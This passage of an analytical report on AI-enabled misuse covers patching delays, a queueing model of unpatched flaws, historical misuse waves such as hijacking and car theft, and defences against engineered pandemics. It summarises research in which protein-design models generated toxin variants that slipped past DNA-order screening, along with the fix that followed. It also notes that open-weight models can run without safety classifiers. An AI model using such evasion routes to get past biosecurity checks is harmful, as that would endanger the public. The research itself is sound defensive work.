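A larger study, daily.dev's *Analysis of one billion CISA KEV remediation records*, supports this. It covers four years of data from 10,000 organisations. The organisations closed 6.5 times as many patching tasks as before, but the share of critical flaws still open after a week rose from 56 to 63 per cent.

The security-testing company Synack found the opposite among its customers, who cut their average time to fix a flaw from 63 days to 38 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026). These organisations pay outsiders to keep testing their systems, so they probably care more about security than most. Both results can be true if the best defenders are getting faster while the typical one falls behind.

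Verizon's 43 days and VulnCheck's 80 do not show that defenders usually win, because half of the flaws stay open longer than the 43-day median patching time and some attacks start long before day 80. An earlier Google analysis, which StackHawk (2026) cites, covered only flaws that attackers first used after disclosure. Attackers had used 12 per cent of them within a day of the fix, 29 per cent within a week and 56 per cent within a month.

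Organisations could do better by first patching the few flaws that attackers use. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 9*, an older study, estimated that a typical organisation can fix 15 per cent of its flaws in a month, ten times what it would need to keep up with new entries on CISA's list of exploited flaws. In June 2026, CISA dropped fixed patching deadlines in favour of this approach, and now recommends fixing the most dangerous flaws within three days. But these flaws are hard to identify. Cyentia found that about 94 per cent of the flaws with reliable evidence of attack were missing from CISA's list.

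### Organisations that patch late or never

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls organisations with old software, few security staff and slow patching "trailing-edge". It cites a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40 per cent used two-factor authentication.

Large organisations can also be slow to install fixes. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, learned in March 2017 of a serious flaw in a program it used to build websites. Staff patched their systems within days but missed one old application, because the company had no complete list of the software it ran. Attackers got in through that application in May, went unnoticed for 76 days and stole the records of about 148 million Americans. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and a proper inventory, but Equifax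 had done neither.

Most such organisations escaped attack because skilled criminals were scarce and had better targets. A small accountancy firm could reasonably spend little on security if an attack was unlikely. The paper argues that AI removes this protection by making each additional attack take little effort. An attacker can scan for every unpatched machine and let AI agents work through the list, as attackers did across 48 countries in the PaperCut campaign. The paper predicts that these organisations will invest more in security only after substantial damage.

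Some hospital computers control equipment that staff can't switch off during treatment or alter without the manufacturer's approval. Installing a fix quickly could endanger patients, so a delay may be the right decision even though attackers could still use the flaw.

Some equipment will never get a fix. Clubic reports that Copeland has issued no updates since March 2026 for XWEB EVO, its refrigeration controller for shops. VulnCheck published 14 flaws in the device, one of which lets an attacker take full control with a single request and no password. Someone tried to attack VulnCheck's decoy devices an hour and forty minutes after the flaws appeared in the US national database.

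In October, attackers sabotaged the refrigeration at about 700 French supermarkets, and the French authorities found controllers from the same product family among the affected equipment. France blames a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. There is no public evidence that AI agents took part, and VulnCheck thinks the attacks on its decoys came from unrelated opportunists. Shops that use these controllers stay exposed until they replace them.

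### Fixes that break things

Patching faster can also break systems. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report that outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency and Apple within about a week in November 2026. They cite CNBC and The Wall Street Journal as suggesting that the rush to patch was breaking systems. The outages could have had several causes, and a suggestion in the press is weaker evidence than a published investigation.

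The explanation is plausible given how many fixes organisations have had to install. Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its monthly release in July, a record at the time, and more than a thousand in November, after an even larger release in October. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found, but a smaller organisation with the same software can't bring in that many people.

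Outages caused by rushed updates can lengthen the window. If an update stops a bank's payments for a day, the bank has good reason to test the next one for longer, which gives attackers more time to use the flaws it fixes. A bad update to a power grid or an air-traffic system could also do some of the damage that the update was supposed to prevent.

### A queue of unpatched flaws

Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, treat unpatched flaws as a queue. New flaws join it, and each leaves when a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it. The defender's capacity is fixed, but successful attacks increase in proportion to the queue's length, because a longer queue gives attackers more flaws to choose from.

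The table compares a world without AI with two worlds with AI. In one, AI makes everything happen four times as fast, including the arrival of new flaws. In the other, everything speeds up by the same amount except patching, which stays at its old speed. The figures are per unit of time, and the last column is calculated from the others.

| Case | New flaws | Patching capacity | Flaws exploited | Share exploited |
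|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 2.5 | 2.06 | 41% |
| AI helps attackers and defenders | 20 | 10 | 8.24 | 41% |
| AI helps attackers only | 20 | 2.5 | 13.23 | 66% |

When AI helps both sides equally, the defender is no worse at dealing with each flaw but suffers four times as many successful attacks. That result depends on AI permanently quadrupling the supply of new flaws. If AI mostly finds old mistakes sooner, the supply should eventually shrink, which the model cannot represent. The model is also built as if every flaw were equally attractive, while real attackers ignore nearly all of them, so its exploited shares are much too high to use as forecasts.

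The more robust lesson is that a modest amount of spare patching capacity makes an organisation much safer, while its security can deteriorate quickly if it runs slightly short. With 100 new flaws per unit of time and enough capacity to patch 100, attackers exploit about 7. Doubling the capacity cuts that to 0.3, and reducing it to a tenth raises it to 84.

Yun and colleagues also examined more than 4,400 flaws in 260 open-source projects. Developers fixed most of them quickly, but enough took so long to fix that a burst of new flaws affected the backlog long afterwards. These delays don't include the time users then took to install the fixes. In simulations with the same data, adjusting patching effort to the size of the backlog cut open flaws by more than 90 per cent on the same budget, though few hospitals could hire and release staff that flexibly.

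### Protection that does not wait for a patch

Automatic updates remove most of the delay in installing fixes. They work well for phones, browsers and small offices, where a brief failure does little harm and nobody has time to test updates. They are riskier in a water-treatment plant, where one faulty update could stop every pump that uses it. Makers can reduce this risk by sending an update to a small share of machines first, but the rest then stay exposed for longer. Automatic updates also don't help products that have no maker to update them.

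Isolation works even when no fix exists. After the supermarket attacks, France's incident-response agency advised shops to take the controllers' management pages off the public internet and restore access through protected networks. The flaw remains, but a stranger can no longer reach it. Isolation makes repairs less convenient, because contractors use remote access to fix equipment without visiting. It also fails if the attacker is already inside the network.

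Fast containment limits what an intruder can do after getting in. Dick O'Brien of the security firm Symantec told a conference in November that organisations should measure how quickly they mitigate rather than how quickly they patch. His example was a September attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, which AI agents carried out after the first break-in. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the institute detected the attack after 19 minutes, began to respond 19 hours later and needed nine more hours to contain it.

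Nearly all of that day was delay after the alarm, so automatically disconnecting the affected machine would have saved far more time than better detection. Many organisations hesitate to adopt automatic disconnection because they fear false alarms. Eurasia Review recommends agreeing in advance which temporary restrictions are safe, who can order them and which services must keep running, and leaving riskier steps to accountable people. This takes planning but little computing power, so it is feasible even for organisations that could never outspend attackers on finding flaws.

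### A peak or a lasting shift

The flood of newly published flaws could be temporary. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, said in November that he saw signs that the wave of AI-prompted patches had peaked. He knows one large project unusually well, but the overall numbers were still rising. Monthly publications doubled from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and the total reached 100,000 by 13 November, which implies roughly 17,000 a month after August. Google's researchers expect growth to continue in the short to medium term.

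The evidence from 2026 suggests that the surge in fixes may pass, but that defenders will keep having less time to install each one. Attackers are likely to stay faster because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, and each new fix gives them another chance to use one.

Even a short surge in fixes can leave a long period of exposure. Suppose a hospital can install 100 fixes a month. It receives 200 a month for six months, then 90 a month. It now has 600 fixes outstanding and clears ten a month, so it needs five years to catch up. If it receives 50 a month after the surge instead, it needs one year. The hospital can reduce its exposure sooner if it starts with the flaws that attackers are using, and sooner still if it also removes machines it no longer needs.

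The number of published flaws is not enough to tell a peak in risk from a lasting shift, because it falls when researchers stop looking as well as when flaws run out. A better test would be to track each month's newly published flaws for 90 days and count those that attackers exploit. If 2026 is a peak, that count should fall during 2027, and the median patching time should drop back towards 32 days or lower. If fewer flaws are published but the number exploited stays high, organisations that patch slowly will be no safer than they are now.

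## Past technologies whose misuse fell, and some whose misuse did not

No data yet show whether AI misuse peaked in 2026, but people have misused older technologies for long enough to show how such waves end. Carlini and colleagues rely on one example, the history of fuzzing. Hijacking and car theft are better documented. Their records show misuse falling steeply after a new defence arrived, but also attackers returning or moving to targets the defence did not cover.

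### Aircraft hijacking

Landes, in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, counts 124 attempts to hijack American airliners from 1968 through 1972, about one every two weeks, and one in 1973. Most of the early hijackers wanted to go to Cuba, and later ones often demanded a ransom. Zwirner's *Aircraft Hijacking May 1961* gives yearly figures from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that also include private planes.

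| Year | Attempts on US aircraft | Hijacker reached the destination or objective |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 22 | 18 |
| 1969 | 40 | 33 |
| 1970 | 27 | 18 |
| 1971 | 27 | 12 |
| 1972 | 31 | 10 |
| 1973 | 2 | 1 |

From 5 January 1973, the US government required airlines to search every passenger and carry-on bag for weapons, though it could have acted sooner. The FAA had set up a task force in February 1969, and *Task force deterrence of air piracy* (Reighard and Dailey, 1978) describes the system it developed, which combined a behavioural profile of likely hijackers with a metal detector. But the airlines had enough political influence to block anything that inconvenienced their customers (Koerner, 2013, *The Skies Belong to Us*), so the task force looked for measures that most travellers wouldn't notice. More than 100 hijackings took place in the nearly four years before everyone had to go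 through a detector.

Some people thought hijacking was a fad that would have passed anyway. Landes tested this by using hijackings abroad as a measure of the fad's strength. He estimated that there would have been 19 to 23 fewer American hijackings in 1968–72 if the fad had been half as strong, and 68 to 78 fewer if the authorities had caught 80 per cent of hijackers instead of 45 per cent. He forecast that without compulsory screening, and with arrest rates still at their 1972 level, the country would have had 41 to 67 more hijackings between 1973 and 1976, on top of the 11 that happened. Screening cost about 26 cents per passenger, but between $3 million and $9 million for each hijacking it prevented, not counting the time passengers spent queuing.

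Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, studied 826 hijacking attempts around the world up to 1985. Their estimates imply that after early 1973 the hazard of another attempt was about 61 per cent lower worldwide, and 80 per cent lower for flights from the United States. They can't attribute the drop to metal detectors alone, because within a month of the screening rule the United States and Cuba agreed to return or prosecute hijackers, and the FAA ordered police to every checkpoint.

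The same study found that successful hijackings encouraged more attempts, while unsuccessful ones did not. Dugan and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that each successful hijacking for transport in the United States led to 0.75 further attempts on average. If a share s of attempts succeeds, each attempt that would have happened anyway results in an average of 1 / (1 − 0.75s) attempts, including itself. That is 2.5 attempts when 80 per cent succeed and 1.3 when 30 per cent do. A defence that makes attacks fail therefore also prevents imitations, which may be one reason such waves can collapse quickly.

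Terrorists seem to have been harder to deter. Their hijackings fell by about 47 per cent after 1973, but the fall was not statistically significant. Dugan and colleagues had only 123 such cases, however, and could not be sure that terrorists responded differently from other hijackers. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention measures, reports that in five pooled studies, airport security led to about six fewer hijackings and seven more attacks of other kinds in each period, with no significant change in the total. According to NSF, the American science-funding agency, Sandler concluded that when terrorists attacked people instead of buildings, there may have been fewer incidents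 but more human harm.

Hijacking returned for a while. Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Figure 3 Worldwide Civil Aviation Hijackings* (2011) lists 21 hijackings of American airliners in 1980 and 17 in 1983, before a run of nine years with none. The deadliest year, 2001, came after that run. Our World in Data's *Airline hijackings were once common but are very rare today* counts 305 hijackings worldwide in 1968–72, which killed 46 people. There were 11 in 2001, but the attacks of 11 September killed 2,996.

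Part of the reason is that airlines had learned from the earlier wave. Zwirner reprints a 1968 Eastern Air Lines memo that told crews to give armed hijackers what they demanded, because experience showed this was safest. That advice, which was good when hijackers wanted to land in Havana, was disastrous when they wanted to crash the plane.

### Car theft

Official figures in Hansard (1992), the record of the British Parliament, show that vehicle thefts in England and Wales rose by more than half between 1988 and 1991. Thefts peaked in 1993, according to Police Professional's *Vehicle theft rises as criminals learn to bypass anti-theft systems*. The later figures below come from The Crime Prevention Website for 2007–08 and from the data service Statista for the other years.

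| Year | Vehicle thefts, England and Wales |
|---|---|
| 1982 | 351,230 |
| 1988 | 366,713 |
| 1991 | 582,300 |
| 1993 | 592,660 |
| 2002–03 | about 307,000 |
| 2007–08 | 159,704 |
| 2013–14 | about 70,000 |
| 2023–24 | 129,159 |

The best-known defence is the electronic immobiliser, which blocks a car's electrical circuits unless the key is in the ignition, so a thief can't start the engine by joining the wires. In 1995 the European Union required one in every new car from October 1998. Manufacturers complied at different times, and *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) uses those differences to separate the device's effect from the general trend. It uses Dutch records for 24 models to compare theft rates for cars made before and after the immobiliser became standard, adjusting for the car's age and model and the year of the theft.

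In an earlier version of their paper, van Ours and Vollaard found that the engine immobiliser reduced a car's risk of theft by 72 per cent. Thieves partly shifted to older cars, whose risk rose by about 26 per cent, so the net reduction was 46 per cent. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), put the net reduction at 40 per cent. Preventing one theft meant fitting 34 cars at €50 each, for a total cost of €1,700. The shift to older cars was temporary, because owners eventually scrapped them.

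Immobilisers explain only part of the fall, since British thefts peaked five years before the rule took effect. Farrell and Brown (2015), in *On the Origins of the Crime Drop*, trace a slowdown in the growth of vehicle crime to better security that makers began fitting to some high-risk models in the mid-1980s. A Home Office report, *Reducing criminal opportunity*, estimates that immobilisers account for 25 to 50 per cent of the drop in stolen vehicles up to 2013.

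The defence also spread slowly, because it came with new cars. According to the Home Office report, as cited by ConservativeHome (2016), a British political website, only half of vehicles in England and Wales had immobilisers by 2000, about ten years after the device came on the market. Without the rule it would have taken even longer. Twenty years after immobilisers appeared, almost 90 per cent of Dutch cars had one, compared with about a third of American cars.

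After roughly ten years, thieves learned to start cars without the original key by reprogramming their electronics. Organised gangs later stole cars with keyless entry systems and exported them. British car thefts rose by 85 per cent between 2013–14 and 2023–24 but remained nearly 80 per cent below their 1993 peak. Of the four paths for yearly risk described earlier, car theft looks most like a fall to a residual level, followed by a smaller second wave.

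### Spam and the Windows worms

Spam, or unwanted bulk email, made up about 85 per cent of all email in 2009, 67 per cent in 2014, 52 per cent in 2018 and 46 per cent in 2023, according to the security company Kaspersky. These figures measure the spam sent, and readers see much less of it because a few large mail providers handle most people's email and discard spam before it arrives. When enough users mark a message as junk, the provider can block every other copy.

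Filtering hurts spammers because so few people buy from them. Kanich et al. (2008), *Spamalytics*, took over part of a spam network and found that nearly 350 million emails advertising a pharmacy produced 28 sales, or one for every 12.5 million messages. At that rate, a filter that stops half of the messages still getting through would halve the spammer's revenue.

No study isolates the effect of filtering as cleanly as the Dutch study does for immobilisers, partly because internet companies also cut off the servers that spammers relied on. When two of them disconnected the hosting company McColo in November 2008, spam fell by more than half overnight, but spammers found other hosts and most of it returned within months. Forecasts of when the problem would end were also poor. Bill Gates said in January 2004 that spam would be solved within two years.

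Worms are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another without anyone opening a file. Several spread through Windows computers in 2003 and 2004, all using flaws for which Microsoft had already released fixes.

| Worm | Appeared | Time since Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer | January 2003 | 6 months |
| Blaster | August 2003 | 26 days |
| Sasser | April 2004 | 17 days |
| Conficker | November 2008 | 29 days |
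| WannaCry | May 2017 | 59 days |

Windows XP came with a firewall, which blocks uninvited connections, when it was released in 2001, but Microsoft left it switched off. In August 2004, a year after the Blaster worm, the company released an update that switched it on by default. Home users no longer had to turn it on themselves, and large outbreaks of worms like Blaster became rare for several years. But the update also changed much else in Windows, and criminals were turning from conspicuous worms to quieter ways of making money, so the firewall probably explains only part of the decline.

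Conficker and WannaCry got past the firewall because offices left open a connection it would normally block, so that their computers could share files. One infected machine could then reach the rest. WannaCry used an attack developed by the US National Security Agency and leaked a month earlier. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and other health trusts in England. The firewall had protected people without their having to do anything, but these offices also needed to install a fix, and many had not.

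### Card fraud, ransomware and drug resistance

Britain finished switching to chip-and-PIN cards in February 2006. These cards are hard to copy and of little use to a thief who doesn't know the PIN. Fraud with lost and stolen cards fell from about £114 million in 2004 to £54 million in 2008, according to the card industry's figures. But people buying by telephone or internet only had to give the details printed on the card. Fraud on these purchases rose from about £151 million to £328 million over the same period, and total losses rose from £505 million to £610 million. Total losses then fell to about £341 million in 2011 as banks added checks on online payments, but passed £600 million again in 2016.

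Ransomware gangs lock an organisation's files and demand money to unlock them. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that victims paid about $980 million in 2021, $570 million in 2022, more than $1.1 billion in 2023 and $810 million in 2024. Payments fell in some years, but defenders have no single checkpoint like airport screening, because gangs get in through stolen passwords, unpatched machines and careless suppliers.

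Ransomware gangs take payment in cryptocurrency, which is hard to block because it reaches them without a bank's approval. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues found that a handful of banks handled the payments for 95 per cent of the spam-advertised medicines, fake luxury goods and software they examined, and a card company could put pressure on those banks.

Antimicrobial resistance differs from the other cases because nobody intends it. Bacteria that survive a drug multiply, so heavy use of an antibiotic gradually makes it less effective. At one London hospital, the share of staphylococcus infections that penicillin could not treat rose from about one in seven in 1946 to more than half in 1948. Doctors began using methicillin as a replacement in 1959 and found resistant strains within about two years. Resistant infections directly caused an estimated 1.14 million deaths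 worldwide in 2021. Each new drug restored doctors' advantage for a time, and software repairs might likewise give defenders only a temporary advantage if stronger AI models keep finding new flaws.

### What the waves that fell had in common

Where misuse fell, one party controlled a point that every attacker had to pass through. Attacks were frequent, and mild enough that defenders could study them and try again. The defence required little of each user.

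| Case | Point of control | Frequent and survivable? | Cost to each user | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | Airport gate | Yes, until 2001 | 26 cents a passenger | Fell; deadliest attack came 28 years later |
| Car theft | Car factory | Yes | €50 a car | Fell; partly returned |
| Spam | Large mail providers | Yes | Almost nothing | Few messages reach readers |
| Worms | Windows default settings | Yes | Nothing | Fell; returned in 2008 and 2017 |
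| Card fraud | Shop terminal, but not online shops | Yes | Almost nothing | Moved online |
| Ransomware | None | Yes, for most victims | High: backups, staff, monitoring | Continues |
| Drug resistance | None | Yes | Varies | Continues |

Seven cases cannot prove that these conditions are necessary, but we can use them to examine how closely catastrophic AI misuse resembles the cases in which misuse fell.

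AI companies can control access to the most capable models only until an open-weight model matches their closed ones. Losing that control matters less because none of the earlier waves of misuse ended when someone took away the attackers' tools. Car thieves could still buy screwdrivers, and spammers still had email programs, but carmakers and email providers could protect the targets. Software makers can sometimes do the same. A browser maker can update almost every copy within days, but a refrigeration controller stays unprotected if its maker has stopped issuing updates. Companies that make DNA to order are an obvious place to check for biological weapons, but no such checkpoint exists once a virus has started to spread.

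Ordinary cyberattacks are frequent and survivable, and investigators can study them, as they did after the PaperCut break-ins. They have no such past cases to study for an attack that cuts off a country's electricity for weeks, or for an engineered pandemic. Defenders can still learn from small attacks about the steps that large ones share, such as getting into a network, but perhaps not what makes an attack catastrophic.

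Software has cheap defences, including automatic updates and checks on new code before release. But airlines and drivers didn't adopt the earlier defences voluntarily, even though those were cheap too. It took a law in both cases, and the low cost mainly made the law easier to accept. Small organisations with old equipment face much higher costs per user, which is one reason ransomware persists.

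Cutting car theft by 40 per cent saves a great deal of money and misery, but the same cut in the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic would leave most of the danger in place. The attackers who remained might also be the most determined ones. If Dugan and colleagues are right that terrorists respond less to the risk of being caught, measures that deter fraudsters may do little against people who want mass death.

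The choice of cases also makes the record look better than it is. People remember hijacking as a wave because it ended, but ransomware has not subsided, so there is no history of its decline. A fairer test would start with a list of threats that experts drew up before the outcomes were known, such as the main computer crimes of 2004, and follow all of them. Spam and worms would be on that list, but so would phishing and card fraud. Narrow categories have the same effect. Hijackings fell after 1973, but in the pooled studies terrorist attacks as a whole did not.

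### What small failures can teach

The most serious reason to doubt these precedents is that societies learned from many failures, each of which they could survive. Trial and error is a reasonable way to reduce car theft but a terrible way to deal with engineered viruses, because a single failure could be catastrophic. Americans lived through 124 hijacking attempts before the government made screening compulsory. If each had carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would have been about 12 per cent. At 1 in 100, it would have been about 71 per cent.

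Defenders can also learn from near misses, exercises and small attacks, so they do not have to wait for a catastrophe. In late 1971, a man who called himself D. B. Cooper hijacked an airliner and parachuted from it with $200,000. Another 17 people tried to imitate him, and all of them failed. Cooper's hijacking had exposed a specific weakness that could be fixed, and aircraft makers or airlines soon altered the rear doors of the planes involved so that nobody could open them in flight.

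A near miss can also fail to create the pressure to spend money on prevention. In December 1994, hijackers seized an Air France plane in Algiers, and French officials came to believe that they meant to crash it in Paris. Commandos stormed the plane in Marseille. The idea of using an airliner as a weapon was therefore public more than six years before the September 2001 attacks, but airlines generally did not reinforce cockpit doors until after them.

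Real outbreaks seem to motivate governments more than exercises do. In 2015, the respiratory disease MERS infected 186 people in South Korea and killed 38. The government then changed the law so that laboratories could get emergency approval for new tests, and in early 2020 the country was testing for Covid-19 on a large scale within weeks. Britain rehearsed a flu pandemic in 2016, in an exercise called Cygnus that exposed serious gaps in its plans, but many of the recommendations were unfinished when Covid-19 arrived. Two countries are too few to settle the matter, and they differ in many other ways.

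Small failures are most likely to help defenders prepare for AI-enabled hacking. From a campaign like the one against PaperCut's users, defenders can learn which organisations patch late, how fast the attackers move and how long the response takes. A far more destructive attack could exploit the same weaknesses. Defenders can also stage such attacks themselves. Natural outbreaks can show how well a country tests, traces and vaccinates, but they are less useful for preparing for a biological attack by someone who chooses a pathogen because it defeats those measures.

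## How fast defences against engineered pandemics can be built

Defending people against an engineered pandemic takes physical work, such as running trials, filling vials, fitting air filters and handing out masks. In hacking, open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. The lag in biology may be longer, but few of these jobs could be finished within it. The length of the window of risk therefore depends on how many years each defence takes to build and how soon AI can guide an unskilled person through an attack.

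### Why many analysts think biology favours attackers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes attackers as having the advantage in biology on the basis of one study, *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), by Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a researcher's summary of the study, lists five differences between attackers and defenders, four of which favour attackers.

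A pathogen multiplies by itself, but a vaccine has to be developed, tested, approved and delivered before it protects anyone. An attack could cost thousands of times less than the vaccines, stockpiles and staff that protect a population, which defenders have to pay for every year. Because attackers choose the pathogen, the time and the place, defenders have to prepare for more than 1,500 known human pathogens and for variants nobody has seen. Attackers can also keep trying after repeated failures, while a single failure by the defenders could be a global catastrophe.

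In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei is pessimistic about defence because he thinks it is slower than attack. Defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment across huge numbers of people, and unless the response is "lightning quick", much of the damage will be done before it takes effect. He wants AI companies to help develop defences but thinks "our expectations on the defensive side should be limited". Until technology shifts the balance towards defence, he would rely mainly on prevention.

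If infections double every four days and nothing slows them, one infection becomes about 33 million after 100 days, or 25 doublings. Real outbreaks slow down as people stay at home or become immune, but a defence that takes 100 days to prepare could still arrive after most of the harm is done.

More computing power may also help defenders less in biology than in software. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a weaker one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that Toner was answering, makes a similar argument and notes that many viruses still have no cure.

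### The case for defenders

The fifth difference in the RAND study favours defenders. They can work openly, share results and use far more money and equipment than attackers, who have to work in secret. According to the summary, this advantage could shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper and AI supplies more of the expertise.

Defenders may be able to stop engineered pandemics even if defence costs more than attack, provided they have enough money. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2022 that Covid-19 would cost the world economy $13.8 trillion by the end of 2024. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for several of the vaccines, cost roughly $18 billion, or about a thousandth as much. Governments could outspend an attacker many thousands of times over and still save money, but it is hard to get them to spend it before an outbreak.

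Attackers may also be rare. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen more than 100,000-fold since 2001, but biological attacks have not visibly become more common. Amodei says the best objection to his own argument is that people may not choose to do what AI could help them do. An attack might infect the attacker, and preparing one could take more patience than most violent people have.

But he considers this weak protection. People able to cause a pandemic have so far been highly trained, with careers to lose, and he fears that AI will give the same ability to people who have the motive but not the training. He thinks an attack probably won't happen as soon as it becomes widely possible, but that the total risk over millions of people and several years is serious.

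He prefers to start prevention with the AI models. Anthropic runs a separate program, a classifier, that detects and blocks answers about biological weapons. For some models, it makes up close to 5 per cent of running costs. No law requires companies to keep such classifiers, and anyone running an open-weight model can leave them out. The remaining defences have to work even when an attacker has a capable AI model.

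### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists often buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Screening software compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and the company reviews any match and checks who the customer is and whether the stated purpose makes sense. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, these checks have made it less likely that anyone can get a known dangerous sequence from a participating company without scrutiny. The checks are less effective against unfamiliar sequences and don't cover companies that don't take part.

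Screening DNA orders is probably the cheapest of the four layers. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* presents automated software that is free to use, keeps orders private and works with benchtop machines, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Companies still have to pay people to investigate flagged orders, and a company that checks carefully may lose business to one that doesn't.

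The main thing missing is a legal duty for providers of synthetic nucleic acids to screen orders. Britain, the United States, New Zealand and the European Union have all put forward guidance or legislation, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*. But in January 2026 Amodei noted that no federal rule required American providers to screen. He cited an MIT study in which 36 of 38 providers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of a dangerous virus. Free screening software weakens the argument that a mandate would disadvantage a country's own companies. Legislators could pass a mandate within a year or two, but customers could still order from countries without one.

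### A gap that opened and partly closed

AI can also weaken screening. The software that DNA companies use mostly looks for resemblance to known sequences, and protein-design models can change a protein's sequence while keeping its shape much the same. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested, entirely in computer simulation, whether this would get dangerous proteins past the software. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* reports that they generated thousands of versions of a toxin with open-source tools, and that most of them might have passed.

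The researchers kept the finding quiet for ten months while they developed a fix with DNA companies, software makers and biosecurity experts. They then distributed the fix to DNA companies around the world and published the finding in October 2025. The corrected software caught far more of the redesigned proteins but still missed a small share.

The simulation did not show whether the redesigned toxins would have worked. A later laboratory study of harmless proteins suggested that the design tools it tested may not be able to change a protein that much and keep it working. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026) reported a harder test of four corrected screening tools. Two exceeded the standard in the American government's framework without further changes, and newer versions of the other two did better than the versions first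 tested. One of these latter two tools had at first raised too many false alarms, and someone has to spend time on each alarm.

Wittmann and colleagues conclude that corrected software works against the design tools in wide use. Several of them work for companies that make screening software or sell DNA, and outsiders have to request the detailed data because publishing it could help attackers. But their conclusion is hardly promotional, since they expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve, and to fail if those tools can make working proteins that barely resemble natural ones.

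Software that predicts what a protein does could replace searches for sequence similarity. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that this is feasible because only a small fraction of all possible proteins do anything, and models can learn the physical rules those proteins obey. It proposes starting with toxins, the easiest case. As of July 2026, no such system was ready for use.

The defenders had no adaptation buffer, since the design tools were already public when the team found the problem. But the fix had to reach only the companies that make DNA, rather than every user, as a fix for an office program must. Future gaps can therefore be fixed quickly, provided researchers find them before attackers do. The developers of the free screening system expect screening to prevent widespread access to pandemic agents for many years, even as advances in protein design gradually weaken it.

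### Spotting an outbreak early

An ordinary laboratory test looks for a specific known virus. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as a nose swab or sewage, and software searches the results for anything dangerous or unfamiliar. It could reveal a new virus before doctors notice an unusual cluster of patients. In the outbreak that doubles every four days, a response that starts 20 days sooner starts when there are 1/32 as many infections.

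Parts of such a system exist. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention collects swabs from volunteers at airports and sequences the viruses it finds. In the winter of 2021–22, this programme detected one form of the Omicron variant 43 days before anyone else reported it in the United States, and a second form seven days before. But the programme was testing for Covid-19, and finding an unknown virus takes far more sequencing.

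Suppose a new virus accounts for one in every 100 million genetic fragments in a city's sewage. Reading a billion fragments would turn up about ten from the virus. At 300 DNA letters per fragment and $2 per billion letters, roughly the price on the largest machines, this would cost about $600. Doing it every day at 50 sites would cost about $11 million a year, plus the cost of collecting samples and paying analysts. A virus that makes up a smaller share of the fragments would cost more to find.

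AI can help sort sequence fragments and judge whether an unfamiliar sequence looks dangerous. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* describes another use, in which researchers design proteins that capture and concentrate a biological agent to make it easier to detect.

The bigger obstacles are a lack of steady funding and of authority to act on a warning. For 2026, the Trump administration proposed cutting the national wastewater programme from about $125 million a year to about $25 million. Governments may also hesitate to close an airport over ten fragments of DNA, since some alarms will be false. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020, but most European governments waited until March to impose major restrictions. Governments would need to agree beforehand what level of evidence triggers which response.

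### Vaccines and treatments in 100 days

In 2021, the G7 countries adopted the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. The first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine took 326 days from the publication of the virus's genome to British authorisation, far faster than any earlier vaccine. In 2024, researchers at Imperial College London estimated that meeting the 100-day target would have prevented about 8.3 million Covid-19 deaths.

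Design took very little of the 326 days. Moderna finalised its vaccine sequence two days after the genome was published, and the first volunteer received a dose on day 65. A perfect AI designer could have saved only those two days, unless its design had also shortened the trials. The rest of the time went on making doses, recruiting tens of thousands of volunteers and waiting for enough of them to catch the disease. Volunteers also needed two doses several weeks apart, and computing cannot speed up the immune response.

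Reaching 100 days depends on doing most of the work beforehand. Viruses belong to families, and researchers can develop and test a prototype vaccine against one member of each dangerous family. If a related virus appears, they already know which part of it to target and what dose is safe, and regulators can authorise the adapted vaccine on evidence about immune responses. American regulators took a similar approach in 2022, asking for Covid-19 boosters matched to newer variants and authorising them about two months later. By then, hundreds of millions of people had received the original vaccines, so regulators had far more safety evidence than they would have for a vaccine against a new virus.

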